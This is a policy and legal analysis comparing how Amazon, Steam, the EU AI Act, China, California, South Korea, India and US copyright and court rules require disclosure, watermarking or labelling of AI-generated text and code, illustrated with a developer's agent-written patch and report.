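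Amazon's test depends on who produced the first version. If the agent drafts a chapter of a programming guide and Ines rewrites nearly all of it, the chapter is AI-generated. If she writes the chapter and the agent rewrites nearly all of it to improve the style, the chapter seems to be AI-assisted, and she doesn't have to disclose it. Elsevier would require a declaration in both cases. Amazon's rule is simpler for an author who remembers how the work began, but it reveals little about how much of the finished book came from AI.

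When the rule began, Amazon did not show authors' answers to customers. The company could use them to decide which books to examine more closely, but a buyer of the guide would learn about the AI only if Ines mentioned it in the book or its description. A disclosure in a cover letter likewise reaches editors but not readers, so most journals also require a statement for readers.

Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, introduced an AI disclosure form for developers in January 2024. The form covered "pre-generated" content, which is anything made with AI during development, and "live-generated" content, which is anything AI creates while someone is playing. For live-generated content, developers must also explain how they will stop the AI from producing anything illegal. Valve reviews the answers before it releases the game and includes much of the disclosure on the game's store page.

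Valve's original form listed code as an example of pre-generated content, alongside art and sound. Read literally, it would have applied to any developer who accepted Copilot's suggestions. In January 2026, Valve rewrote the form to exclude efficiency gains from AI-powered development tools. Developers must now disclose AI-generated content that players see or hear, such as artwork, sound, story and translated text. If Ines makes a game and her agent writes all the code, she doesn't have to disclose that, but she must disclose even a single AI-generated painting on a wall in the game.

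Open-source projects have good reason to ask about code, because their maintainers have to read it and look after it for years. Most players never see a game's code, and many care a great deal about whether a person drew its art, but a flaw in agent-written code could expose their accounts or delete their saved games. That would do them more harm than the painting, yet Steam's form doesn't require Ines to tell them that an agent wrote the code.

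## What does the EU AI Act require, and why does it leave out source code?

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires vendors to put machine-readable marks in the text their systems generate. It also requires some of the companies and people who publish AI-generated text to label it. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, leaves source code out of the marking duty because, in its view, the duty exists to stop AI content from deceiving people, and source code is meant for computers.

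Both duties come from Article 50, which began to apply on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated July 20, explain how the Commission reads the article. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The exclusion of source code appears only in the guidelines, not in Article 50, so a court could reject it.

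### Who has to mark text

The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and offers it in the EU under its own name. The vendor of Ines's agent is a provider even if it is based outside the EU. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. If Ines uses the agent at work, her employer is the deployer, and the European Commission does not count her as one.

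People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duties as deployers. The Commission gives the example of students who use AI to write their homework. The vendor must still mark the text, whoever asked for it.

Open-source volunteers are harder to classify, and the guidelines don't discuss them. The Commission treats an activity as professional if someone regularly earns money from it or does it as part of a business, trade or occupation. Ines is probably exempt if she fixes a program unpaid in her free time. But if she fixes it because her employer depends on it, her employer is probably a deployer, even though the project pays nobody.

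The project that merges her patch doesn't seem to be a deployer either, since it only distributes what someone else made with AI. The Commission encourages platforms and others who pass on AI-generated content to preserve its marks, but the Act doesn't require this. Maintainers who want to know about the agent's part have to rely on their own rules.

Article 50(2) requires vendors to mark the audio, images, video and text their systems generate so that software can recognise it, and to give people a way to check for the mark. The Act lets vendors choose the method, such as a watermark or signed metadata, a record attached to a file in a form that reveals tampering. The method must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other vendors' systems, but only as far as is technically feasible, taking cost into account.

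### Why the Commission leaves out source code

The guidelines define text as characters or numbers in a sequence that people can read and interpret. Ines's patch fits that definition because any programmer can read it. The Commission therefore needed a separate exclusion to keep code out.

The European Commission defines source code as content in "a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language" intended for a computer to interpret, compile or execute. The exclusion also covers database queries, software libraries and configuration files in formats such as YAML and JSON, and "may" cover plain-language comments that form an integral part of the code. In Ines's patch, it covers the 200 lines, any settings file the agent changed and, most likely, a comment explaining why a function checks for an empty file.

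The duty in Article 50(2) is meant to help people recognise AI-generated content, and so to reduce deception and manipulation and protect trust in public information. The Commission concludes from this purpose that the duty doesn't target content that is unrelated to it and that people can't perceive or aren't meant to interpret, verify or act on.

This reasoning suits a compiled program better than source code. Maintainers interpret and verify source code whenever they review a patch, and they act on it when they merge or reject the change. The Commission's conclusion is easier to defend than its wording, because a function does the same thing whoever wrote it, whereas a false news report misleads readers about events. Maintainers mostly want to know about AI for other reasons, such as doubtful licensing and deciding where to spend their review time. Article 50 was not written to solve those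 problems, and the exclusion leaves projects free to deal with them as they like.

A practical argument also supports the exclusion, although the guidelines don't make it. A text watermark subtly shifts a model's choice of words, and code often leaves little choice. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports concern that detectors will raise false alarms on repetitive code and configuration files. Requiring marks in code could therefore have led to many people being wrongly accused of using AI for code they wrote themselves.

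### Where code ends and text begins

The word "markup" in the definition could, if read literally, extend the exclusion to most articles on the web and to READMEs, the files that introduce projects to their users. Web pages use HTML, a markup language, and programmers usually write READMEs in a simpler one called Markdown.

The European Commission can't have intended to exempt all markup, because its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary compliance guide that independent experts drafted, lists HTML files among the formats whose text vendors should mark. A more sensible reading exempts the tags that tell a browser where a paragraph begins but not the paragraph itself, which is for people. Vendors would then have to mark a README that their agent wrote. The guidelines don't settle the point, but Anthropic doesn't seem to treat all markup as exempt. United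 Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* reports that Anthropic attaches signed metadata to SVG images, and SVG is a markup language.

Many projects use software that collects the code comments describing each function and publishes them as an online manual. The comments are probably exempt, but the same text probably isn't once it appears in the manual. When the agent writes a comment, the vendor can't know whether someone will later publish it this way.

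It is also unclear whether the source code exemption covers commit messages. They look like text, because people read them and computers don't execute them. But they might count as "contextual information", which the Commission exempts when it is an integral part of the code. This matters little in practice, because most commit messages are too short for the watermark that the Code of Practice requires.

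### Editing, translation and internal documents

Vendors don't have to mark text if the AI only helped with standard editing or made no substantial change to what the user supplied. The European Commission gives grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing, formatting and translation as examples. Vendors must mark summaries, as well as rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. If Ines writes her crash report in French and has a chatbot translate it, the vendor doesn't have to mark the translation, but it would have to mark a one-page summary of the report.

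In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), published on July 3, four technology industry associations argued that neither translations nor summaries should automatically need a mark. The final guidelines exempt translations but not summaries. Elsevier is stricter about translations and requires authors to declare those made with AI.

The line between polishing and rewriting is as blurred here as it is for journals, but the vendor has to draw it rather than the author, and marking everything is simpler. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that communications teams could put an AI signature on press releases they wrote themselves and only asked Claude to tidy or translate. According to Android Authority, Anthropic accepts that a mark shows only that Claude may have processed the text. Marks may therefore appear on a lot of text that the law exempts,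 which makes each mark less informative.

Another exception covers strictly technical output intended only for a limited group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations. It applies only if the company has safeguards to keep the output from leaving those organisations. The Commission's examples include engineering designs and internal documentation processes.

The vendor should probably mark Ines's crash report even if it stays inside her company. The exception excludes AI systems that vendors offer to the public, and an agent that anyone can subscribe to appears to be one. The vendor also can't tell whether she will forward the report to a customer. A company that built its own documentation tool and prevented the output from leaving its network would have a better claim to the exception.

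### Labels on published text

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Readers must be able to see the label without special software by the time they first see the text, so a hidden watermark from the vendor isn't enough.

The European Commission considers text published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, even if it's behind a paywall. Posts on a company's internal network don't count. The text must also communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, the environment, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that merits public debate.

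The Commission's examples of text that needs a label unless someone has reviewed it include a newspaper's AI summary of an article about a town council decision, a weather service's storm warning and investor reports on a listed company's website. Fantasy novels and most advertisements and product descriptions are exempt. A consultant's advice to a client about complying with the law is also exempt, because the consultant doesn't publish it.

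A blog post by Ines's employer about repairing a damaged settings file probably needs no label. A post explaining that the same crash exposed customers' passwords could well concern consumer safety or public security, and whether it needs a label then depends on what happened before the company published it.

### Human review in place of a label

Deployers needn't label a text if it has had human review or editorial control, and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Reviewers must have relevant knowledge, examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. An editor with control must be able to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Correcting the spelling isn't enough, and neither is automated review or a quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the content.

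Whoever holds editorial responsibility has ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the public should be able to find their identity and contact details easily. The exception also stops applying if AI makes a substantive change after the review. If an editor approves Ines's post and she then has the agent shorten it, someone may need to review it again.

The European Commission gives examples on both sides:

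| No label needed | Label needed |
|---|---|
| A newspaper article that AI altered and the editor-in-chief checked, with the publisher responsible | Articles on EU policy that a website posts without deliberate human review |
| An academic blog with internal peer review, for which a research centre takes responsibility | Articles that a second AI system reviewed and a person checked only for grammar |
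| A listed company's sustainability report that professionals, such as compliance staff, reviewed | A self-published AI book on climate change that no competent person reviewed |

Another exempt example is a translation of a human-written article, where a person has reviewed the translation. This implies that an unreviewed machine translation could need a label under Article 50(4), even though the vendor doesn't have to mark it under Article 50(2).

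At a small company, Ines may be the only person who understands the crash. The guidelines don't require the reviewer to be someone other than the author, so her own careful check would probably count if the company took public responsibility for the post.

The exception lets publishers take responsibility for an article instead of disclosing that AI wrote it, and readers can find out who is responsible. The Linux kernel's developers reached a similar arrangement when they dropped the Assisted-by tag and kept the sign-off. Kubernetes and most journals with AI policies ask for both disclosure and responsibility.

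For a reader worried about false claims, editorial review is a reasonable substitute for a label. An article that a named editor has fact-checked is probably safer to rely on than a labelled one that nobody has read. But editorial review doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether a person wrote the piece, perhaps because they subscribed for a particular columnist's judgement.

The exception also affects how readers interpret the label. According to the Code of Practice, labels are meant to show a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. But if reviewed text needs no label, readers who know the rule may take a label to mean that nobody checked the text. This gives publishers a reason to review their AI text, or to claim that they did.

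Such a claim could be hard to disprove. Under the guidelines, an editorial policy alone doesn't prove that a review took place. But under the European Commission's Code, publishers outside the regulated media need only describe their review arrangements in general terms, not document each review. An authority investigating one blog post might find a policy and a named editor but no evidence of whether the editor had read the post.

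### When an agent writes to the maintainers

Article 50(1) could require disclosure in the discussion of a patch even though Article 50(2) doesn't require it in the code. Vendors must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission lists coding agents among these systems. The Commission exempts coding assistants available only to professional developers, who are unlikely to mistake one for a person.

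The maintainers reviewing Ines's patch can make that mistake if the agent answers their questions through her account, because they would have good reason to think she is writing. The Commission expects an agent to disclose that it is an AI, and whom it is acting for, wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. The Commission doesn't mention pull requests, but its expectation seems to cover replies that an agent posts there, and the vendor would have to design the agent to include the notice.

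If Ines reads a draft reply and posts it herself, the maintainers are dealing with her, so no notice is needed. Here too, having a person check the text and take responsibility for it replaces disclosure.

### The rules applied to Ines's work

The table assumes that Ines works for a company, used a widely available agent and had it generate each item. "Probably" and "unclear" mark points that the guidelines leave open.

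| Work | Must the vendor mark it? | Must the employer label it? |
|---|---|---|
| The patch | No | Probably not, since it doesn't inform the public |
| Comments in the code | Probably not | Probably not |
| README | Probably | Only in the unlikely case that it covers a matter of public interest |
| Commit message | Unclear, but usually too short for a watermark | Probably not |
| Internal crash report | Probably | No, because the company doesn't publish it |
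| Public blog post | Yes | Only if it covers a matter of public interest and lacks proper review or editorial responsibility |

Ines has no obligations under Article 50 in any of these cases. Her employer has to add a label in one or two of them at most, and can usually avoid this by having someone competent check the text.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Code, published on June 10, 2026, sets out specific steps for meeting the marking duty. Vendors that sign it must watermark free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, if it is longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 150 English words. Such text needs only one layer of marking because plain characters can't carry metadata. Text in a PDF, Word or HTML file needs two layers, a watermark and signed metadata. If the agent exports Ines's report as a PDF, the file should have both, but if she copies the text out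 of a chat window, only the watermark can go with it.

The European Commission also wants signatories to provide free tools for detecting their marks, and open them to the public if the public may see the content. Watermarks in free-form text are less reliable, so vendors may for now restrict detectors for them to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. The Code doesn't mention software maintainers, so a project that suspects AI wrote Ines's report may have no way to check. By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make their detection systems work together, for example through a shared method of access or a signal in the content that identifies the right detector.

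Visible labels remain largely up to the user. The Code encourages vendors to offer a button that adds one, but users decide whether to press it. Where Article 50(4) requires a label, deployers that have signed the Code must use an icon or label with the letters "AI". For text, they can put it near the headline and may label only the part that AI produced.

According to the European Commission (2026), 103 organisations had signed the vendors' section by November 18, and 219 had signed the deployers' section. Because some signed both, the total was 266 organisations. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the vendors' section. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the Commission formally found the Code adequate on July 8 and that a board of EU member states endorsed that finding the next day.

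Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to prove compliance some other way. The guidelines suggest that they compare their own measures with the Code's, and warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. The industry associations objected in July that this would turn a voluntary Code into a minimum standard. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance, because the authorities still decide whether a signatory has met the Act's requirements (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*).

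### Deadlines, fines and vendors' first steps

Vendors got one extension to the August 2 start date, for systems already on the market by then. They had until December 2 to start marking those systems' output. The extension came from the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the EU's member states formally adopted on June 29, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The extension didn't cover labels, which deployers have had to use since August. Text generated before August 2 but published later also needs a label if it meets the other conditions.

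Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000. National authorities enforce most of the rules, while the Commission's AI Office supervises vendors whose systems run on their own general-purpose models. Anyone who believes a company has broken the rules can complain.

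Anthropic moved early, marking text from launch in Claude models released since August 2, and said it was working to add marks to older models. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the watermark has no visible label and can't be turned off. Anthropic applies it worldwide, and InfoQ reports that it also operates in Claude Code. The law doesn't require marks in the code that Claude Code writes, but a watermark that works through word choice could still end up there unless Anthropic filters it out.

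InfoQ also found that Google had added SynthID, its watermarking system, to Gemini. It reported that OpenAI and Meta combine signed metadata with hidden watermarks for images. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that some users feared watermarks would make AI writing worse, but experts rejected this.

Vendors have been slower to let people check the marks. Anthropic has limited its detector to selected users, including companies that need to check their own Claude output, but plans to widen access. On the day the extension ended, the EUobserver journalist Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large AI companies were struggling to let the public check text. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, told Byrne that he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective public detectors. Ball (2026) had similarly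 argued in October, in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, that a vendor could comply fully while readers learned nothing from the mark.

For Ines, this is nearly the opposite of what maintainers might want. She can turn off the trailer that shows them an agent committed her code, but not the watermark in her report, which they probably can't detect.

### Whether users may remove marks

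Article 50 doesn't forbid users to remove a mark, because the marking duty binds only vendors. But signatories to the Code of Practice must prohibit users and third parties from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata marks, either in their terms of use or in the system's documentation. Security audits, research and changes that keep the metadata accurate are exempt. If Ines strips the signed metadata from her PDF to hide the agent's part, she doesn't violate Article 50, though she may break her agreement with the vendor.

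The required prohibition covers only metadata. Ines could rewrite the report until its watermark disappeared without breaching that prohibition, although a vendor's own terms might be stricter. For open-source AI systems, the European Commission's Code calls only for developers to tell users that they shouldn't remove metadata marks. People who run such a system on their own computers also control how it chooses words, so they can generate text without a watermark.

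The web page for the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes the Code as adding no obligations beyond the Act. That is hard to reconcile with the Code's compulsory ban on removing metadata, which Article 50 doesn't mention. The Commission may see the ban as part of the vendor's duty to make marks robust. But it is a new restriction for users, who are unlikely to notice it in a vendor's terms.

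Signatories may not supply or promote tools for defeating the marks, but other developers can. InfoQ reports that one free removal tool gained thousands of stars on GitHub in less than a day after vendors began marking text. It deletes metadata and rewrites passages to disrupt the watermark.

None of these rules seems to cover the Co-authored-by trailer on Ines's commit. Article 50(2) doesn't require the trailer if the Commission is right about source code, and the vendor provides a setting that turns it off. Under Article 50, Ines can delete the trailer for any reason, and only her employer or the project can tell her to keep it.

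## What do laws outside the EU require?

China requires AI services to label the text they generate, but users can ask for text without a visible label and take on the duty to label it themselves. California's main labelling law requires vendors to mark images, video and audio, but not text or code. Other US rules require people to disclose AI-generated text or code in particular situations, such as registering a copyright or, in some courts, filing a brief.

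### China's visible and hidden labels

China's labelling measures took effect on September 1, 2025. They cover AI-generated text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and "other information", according to the unofficial translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). A mandatory national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), took effect the same day and sets out what the labels must look like. According to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, such standards have almost the force of law and often matter more to companies' compliance staff than the laws themselves.

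Vendors must add visible labels to text from services that imitate a person's writing or conversation. If an agent writes Ines's crash report in a chat window, the vendor can label the text itself or show a notice in the window. If she downloads the report, the file must contain a visible label. The label can be a phrase that mentions both AI and generation (or synthesis), such as "AI-generated", or a small mark with the letters "AI". The vendor can put it at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle.

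Vendors must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Under the standard, the label for Ines's report might look like this:

```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1","ContentProducer":"ExampleAI",
"ProduceID":"000417","ReservedCode1":"",
"ContentPropagator":"ExampleAI","PropagateID":"000417",
"ReservedCode2":""}}
```

The "1" means that AI generated the content. The next two fields identify the vendor and give the report a unique number. The reserved fields can hold a digital signature that reveals tampering. The label doesn't include Ines's name, but the vendor could probably use the number to find her account.

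China encourages vendors to add watermarks as well but doesn't require them, so if Ines pastes the text of her report into a web page, the page may carry no hidden mark. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, expects signatories to watermark all but short texts.

Platforms that publish users' content must also look for the hidden label and, if they find one, display a notice that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares AI use, the notice says that the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI. A platform could therefore label a report that Ines wrote herself as suspected AI. The measures forbid labelling that harms people's lawful rights, but they include no procedure for contesting a notice.

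### Asking for text without a visible label

Under Article 9 of the measures, Ines can ask the vendor for a report without a visible label. The vendor may agree once its service agreement makes clear that she is responsible for labelling the report and for how she uses it. It must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The vendor can also refuse, because the article doesn't entitle users to output without a visible label.

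The exception covers only visible labels, so the metadata stays in the file. If Ines then publishes the report on an online platform, she must declare that AI generated it and use the platform's labelling function. If she keeps it as private notes, the measures don't require her to label it.

This arrangement lets users decide how their private drafts look while preserving disclosure to the public. Like the Linux kernel's tag, it relies on users to be honest when they publish, but a Chinese platform can compare a user's declaration with the metadata. Users lose some privacy, since the vendor has to keep a record linked to a request that may have had an innocent purpose, such as pasting a paragraph into a letter.

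Article 10 of China's measures forbids any person or organisation to "maliciously" delete, alter, forge or conceal a label, or to provide tools for doing so. Article 50 of the EU AI Act contains no such ban. The measures don't define "maliciously". Ines could probably delete the label if she had rewritten the whole report herself, but not if she wanted to pass off the agent's report as her own. Penalties come from China's other internet laws.

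### Does China require labels on code?

Neither China's labelling measures nor its labelling standard mentions source code. The definition of AI-generated content is broad enough to include it, and China has no explicit exemption like the European Commission's. But the labelling methods suit documents and media much better than programs.

A visible label in Ines's patch would have to be a comment, because other text could stop the program from running. Some configuration formats, including standard JSON, don't allow comments. The hidden label is no easier to add, because the measures define metadata as information in a file's header, which an ordinary source file doesn't have. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Text Content*, China's cybersecurity standards committee adopted a guide to hidden labels in text files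 in August 2025, so vendors have more detailed instructions for documents than for code.

The trailers that coding agents add by default wouldn't satisfy the standard's wording either. "Co-authored-by: Codex" doesn't refer to AI or generation, and it appears in the commit message rather than in the file itself.

The purpose of the measures also suggests that they don't cover code. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) describes a guesthouse owner who posted an AI video of himself with a luxury car and then got calls from old friends asking for loans. Code in a patch seldom deceives people this way. A cautious vendor would probably show a notice in the agent's chat window, label exported reports and leave source files unlabelled, but a regulator could read the definition more strictly.

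### California's AI Transparency Act

California's legislature passed the AI Transparency Act in 2024 and has amended it twice. *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved the start date to August 2, 2026, the day the EU's rules began to apply. SB 1000, the later amendment, became law on September 30, 2026 and took effect immediately.

The Act's definition of a generative AI system includes systems that produce text, but according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, vendors' duties apply only to images, video, audio and combinations of them. If Ines's agent writes the patch and the report and draws a diagram for the report, the Act requires a mark only in the diagram.

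An early draft, the California Legislature's *SB942*, would have required vendors to provide a tool for checking text too. *SB 1000* (2026), a later analysis of SB 1000 by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, suggests one reason for caution. It describes progress towards standards for watermarking images and video, but says that how to watermark text is "far less clear".

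For the media it does cover, California's original Act required vendors to let users choose whether to add a visible label. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed this requirement but kept the compulsory hidden mark. As far as technically feasible, the mark must record the vendor, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, and be extremely difficult to remove. SB 1000 also extended the Act to small vendors by dropping a threshold of one million monthly users.

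The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, even when neither is true. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that a visible label is the easiest way for people to learn where content came from. Becker's worry is reasonable, especially when many tools add no label, but the original Act only required vendors to offer an optional label. Removing that requirement gives users less control and doesn't correct any assumptions people already make about unlabelled content.

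The Act may still affect some documents from January 1, 2027. Large social media, file-sharing and messaging platforms and search engines will have to detect standard provenance data in the content they distribute, show it to users and not knowingly strip it. Under the 2025 amendment, this duty applies to "content", without being limited to images, video and audio. If a vendor puts signed metadata in the PDF of Ines's report, a large file-sharing platform might have to preserve it, even though California didn't require the vendor to add it.

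*California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also announced a ban on deleting digital watermarks. The announcement doesn't limit the ban to particular media. If it covers text, California could forbid Ines from removing a watermark that a vendor added to her report only to comply with EU law.

### South Korea and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users about it in advance and to label its output. The Act's definition of generative AI includes systems that produce text and "other outputs", so the Act covers Ines's report and could cover her patch. The duty applies to companies that supply AI products and services, not to people who only use them. Vendors may use a mark that only software can read if they also tell the user that AI generated the output. The government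 promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

India's rules for online platforms, as amended in February 2026, are narrower. The labelling duty covers audio, images and video that look real, and excludes the ordinary preparation of documents, so it doesn't require a label on Ines's report or patch.

### Registering copyright in the United States

In the United States, the Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* of March 2023 requires anyone registering a copyright to disclose AI-generated material if the work contains more than a minimal amount of it. The Office considers material minimal if it would be too slight or routine to qualify for copyright even if a person had written it. An applicant would usually have to disclose a 200-line AI-generated patch, but not a few variable names completed by AI.

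The US Copyright Office's application form has a section for limiting the claim, where the applicant describes the human author's contribution and excludes the rest, for example as "computer code generated by artificial intelligence". The applicant shouldn't list the AI tool or its vendor as an author. Someone unsure how to divide the work can state that it contains AI-generated material, and the Office will follow up.

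The guidance applies to software because US law treats computer programs as literary works. Suppose Ines owns a program with 10,000 lines of her own code and adds a 2,000-line module that an agent wrote. She can register the program but has to exclude the module. She can claim any parts of the module she rewrote, and may also be able to claim a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated pieces. In January 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control over the output to make them its author, so she can't claim the module just because she wrote detailed instructions.

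This is harder for a program that has grown through thousands of small commits. A developer who turned off trailers and kept no other record may not know which lines to exclude. Trailers would help only a little, since they don't show which of an agent's lines remain after later edits.

If Ines doesn't disclose the AI-generated module, the Office can cancel the registration when it finds out. A court can also disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information that would have led the Office to refuse it. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court decided that an honest mistake about the law can excuse inaccurate information, so someone who didn't know about the AI rule has some protection. Knowingly making a false statement about an important fact is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $2,500.

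Ines wouldn't lose copyright in her own 10,000 lines. But the owner of a US work generally has to register it, or be refused registration, before suing for infringement, and has to register in time to recover some damages and legal fees. She could correct the omission with a supplementary registration. She could also avoid the question by not registering, as many open-source developers do.

### AI use in court filings

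A lawyer who drafts a brief with AI may have to disclose that, depending on the court and sometimes on the judge.

In May 2023 Judge Brantley Starr, of the federal trial court for the Northern District of Texas, ordered lawyers to certify in each case either that AI would draft no part of their filings or that a person would check any AI-drafted language against printed reports or traditional legal databases. The whole court later adopted a simpler rule, which requires a disclosure on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI. A judge can also ask which parts were prepared with it. Filing a brief without the disclosure counts as certifying that nobody used generative AI to prepare it.

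Under that last provision, omitting a disclosure certifies that no AI was used, whereas a missing Assisted-by trailer doesn't show whether it was. A Texas lawyer who uses AI and doesn't mention it has therefore made a false certification. The rule doesn't exempt minor help, so a lawyer who had a chatbot shorten one paragraph would be wise to disclose it.

The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from the same Texas court, considered a similar certificate in late 2023. In June 2024 it decided not to adopt one and reminded lawyers that they already had to check the accuracy of their filings. The company's lawyer might therefore have to disclose AI use in the original case but not on appeal.

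The Fifth Circuit's position is easier to defend if the main concern is invented case citations. Under federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing already certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, much as a Signed-off-by line certifies the right to submit code. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge used those rules, without needing a disclosure rule, to fine two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted fictitious cases from ChatGPT and stood by them when questioned. A separate AI certificate may still remind a careless lawyer to check citations before filing, which would spare the court and the other side some work.

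A California law signed in September 2026 prohibits lawyers from fully handing over core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to the Governor's announcement. As the announcement describes it, the law keeps lawyers responsible for their work and doesn't require them to tell the court when they use AI.

### The constitutional limit on compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people say things, so a law requiring Ines to label her own writing would raise a First Amendment problem. The amendment doesn't apply to private bodies, so it doesn't stop Kubernetes, a journal or an employer from requiring or forbidding disclosure.

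The US Supreme Court held in *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) that New Hampshire couldn't punish a driver for covering the state motto on his number plate. *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) extended the protection against compelled speech to statements of fact. North Carolina had required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities. The Court struck down the rule because the required disclosure changed the content of the fundraisers' appeal. Laws that regulate speech by its content usually have to serve a compelling government interest and be narrowly tailored to it.

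Ines could also rely on *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), which protected a woman's right to distribute unsigned leaflets. The Court treated an author's name as part of the content, which the author may include or leave out. A statement about the tools used to write a blog post seems similar. But the Court also said in *Riley* that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. A state could argue that AI use, like professional status, is a short fact that helps the audience judge who is addressing them.

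A law against bots that pose as voters would address a specific deception. A court would probably be more sympathetic to it than to a law covering every essay a chatbot helped edit, which would burden a lot of honest writing. Ines could also object that her own edits had made a compulsory "AI-generated" label false.

### Commercial labels and code

The government has more freedom to require factual statements in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the US Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer to mention in advertisements that clients who lost might still owe costs. Under that ruling, a state can require purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against notices that California required from pregnancy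 centres, partly because the state hadn't shown that one of them addressed a real harm.

Two appeals court decisions about food are closer precedents for labels on how something was made. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), a court blocked Vermont's labels for milk from cows treated with a growth hormone because consumers' curiosity alone didn't justify them. In *American Meat Institute v. US Department of Agriculture* (2014), another court upheld labels showing which country meat came from, citing the long history of such labels and consumers' interest in choosing. A state could better defend AI labels on commercial text if it showed that readers were being misled, not only that many wanted to know whether AI was used.

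A duty to disclose would be easier to defend if it fell on vendors rather than writers. A notice that a chatbot is an AI describes the vendor's own product and leaves Ines free to say what she likes. A compulsory text watermark is harder to defend because it affects the wording of a document she may publish as her own.

California's election laws show how a badly designed label can fail. Legal proceedings have blocked two of the state's three 2024 laws on election deepfakes, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge held that one of them, AB 2839, violated the First Amendment. The label it required on parody videos was so large that it would have filled the screen of the plaintiff's video. The judge set aside the other, AB 2655, because it conflicted with a federal law that protects online platforms, so that ruling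 offers little guidance on labels. Advertisers have since objected similarly to a California law on disclosing AI-generated performers, saying it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026).

Disability Rights California warned legislators that labeling AI-generated voices could reveal the disabilities of people who use them to speak, and make those people's own words seem synthetic. Until 2029, SB 1000 exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology. A law covering text would also need to consider people who rely on AI to write because of a disability.

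Federal appeals courts have also held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), although *Corley* gave the government more room to regulate what code does when it runs. A law requiring an AI trailer in every commit would regulate what developers say about their code rather than what the code does, so *Corley* might not help the government much.

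The rules for copyright applications and court filings are less open to such a challenge because they don't control what Ines tells the public. An applicant gives the Copyright Office facts the office needs to decide a claim, and courts have wide authority over what lawyers file.

### The rules compared

The table shows how the rules would apply to text and code, as of late 2026.

| Law or rule | Who must act | Text covered? | Code covered? | May the user decline? |
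|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | Vendors, platforms and users who publish online | Yes | Neither named nor exempted | Yes for the vendor's visible label, if the vendor agrees, but the user must label the text when publishing it online; no for the hidden label |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Vendors, and large platforms from 2027 | Vendors needn't mark it, but platforms may have to preserve existing marks | Vendors needn't mark it | No mark required for text or code |
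| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that offer AI products and services | Yes | Not named, but possibly | No opt-out in the Act |
| India's platform rules | Platforms and AI services | No | No | No label required for text or code |
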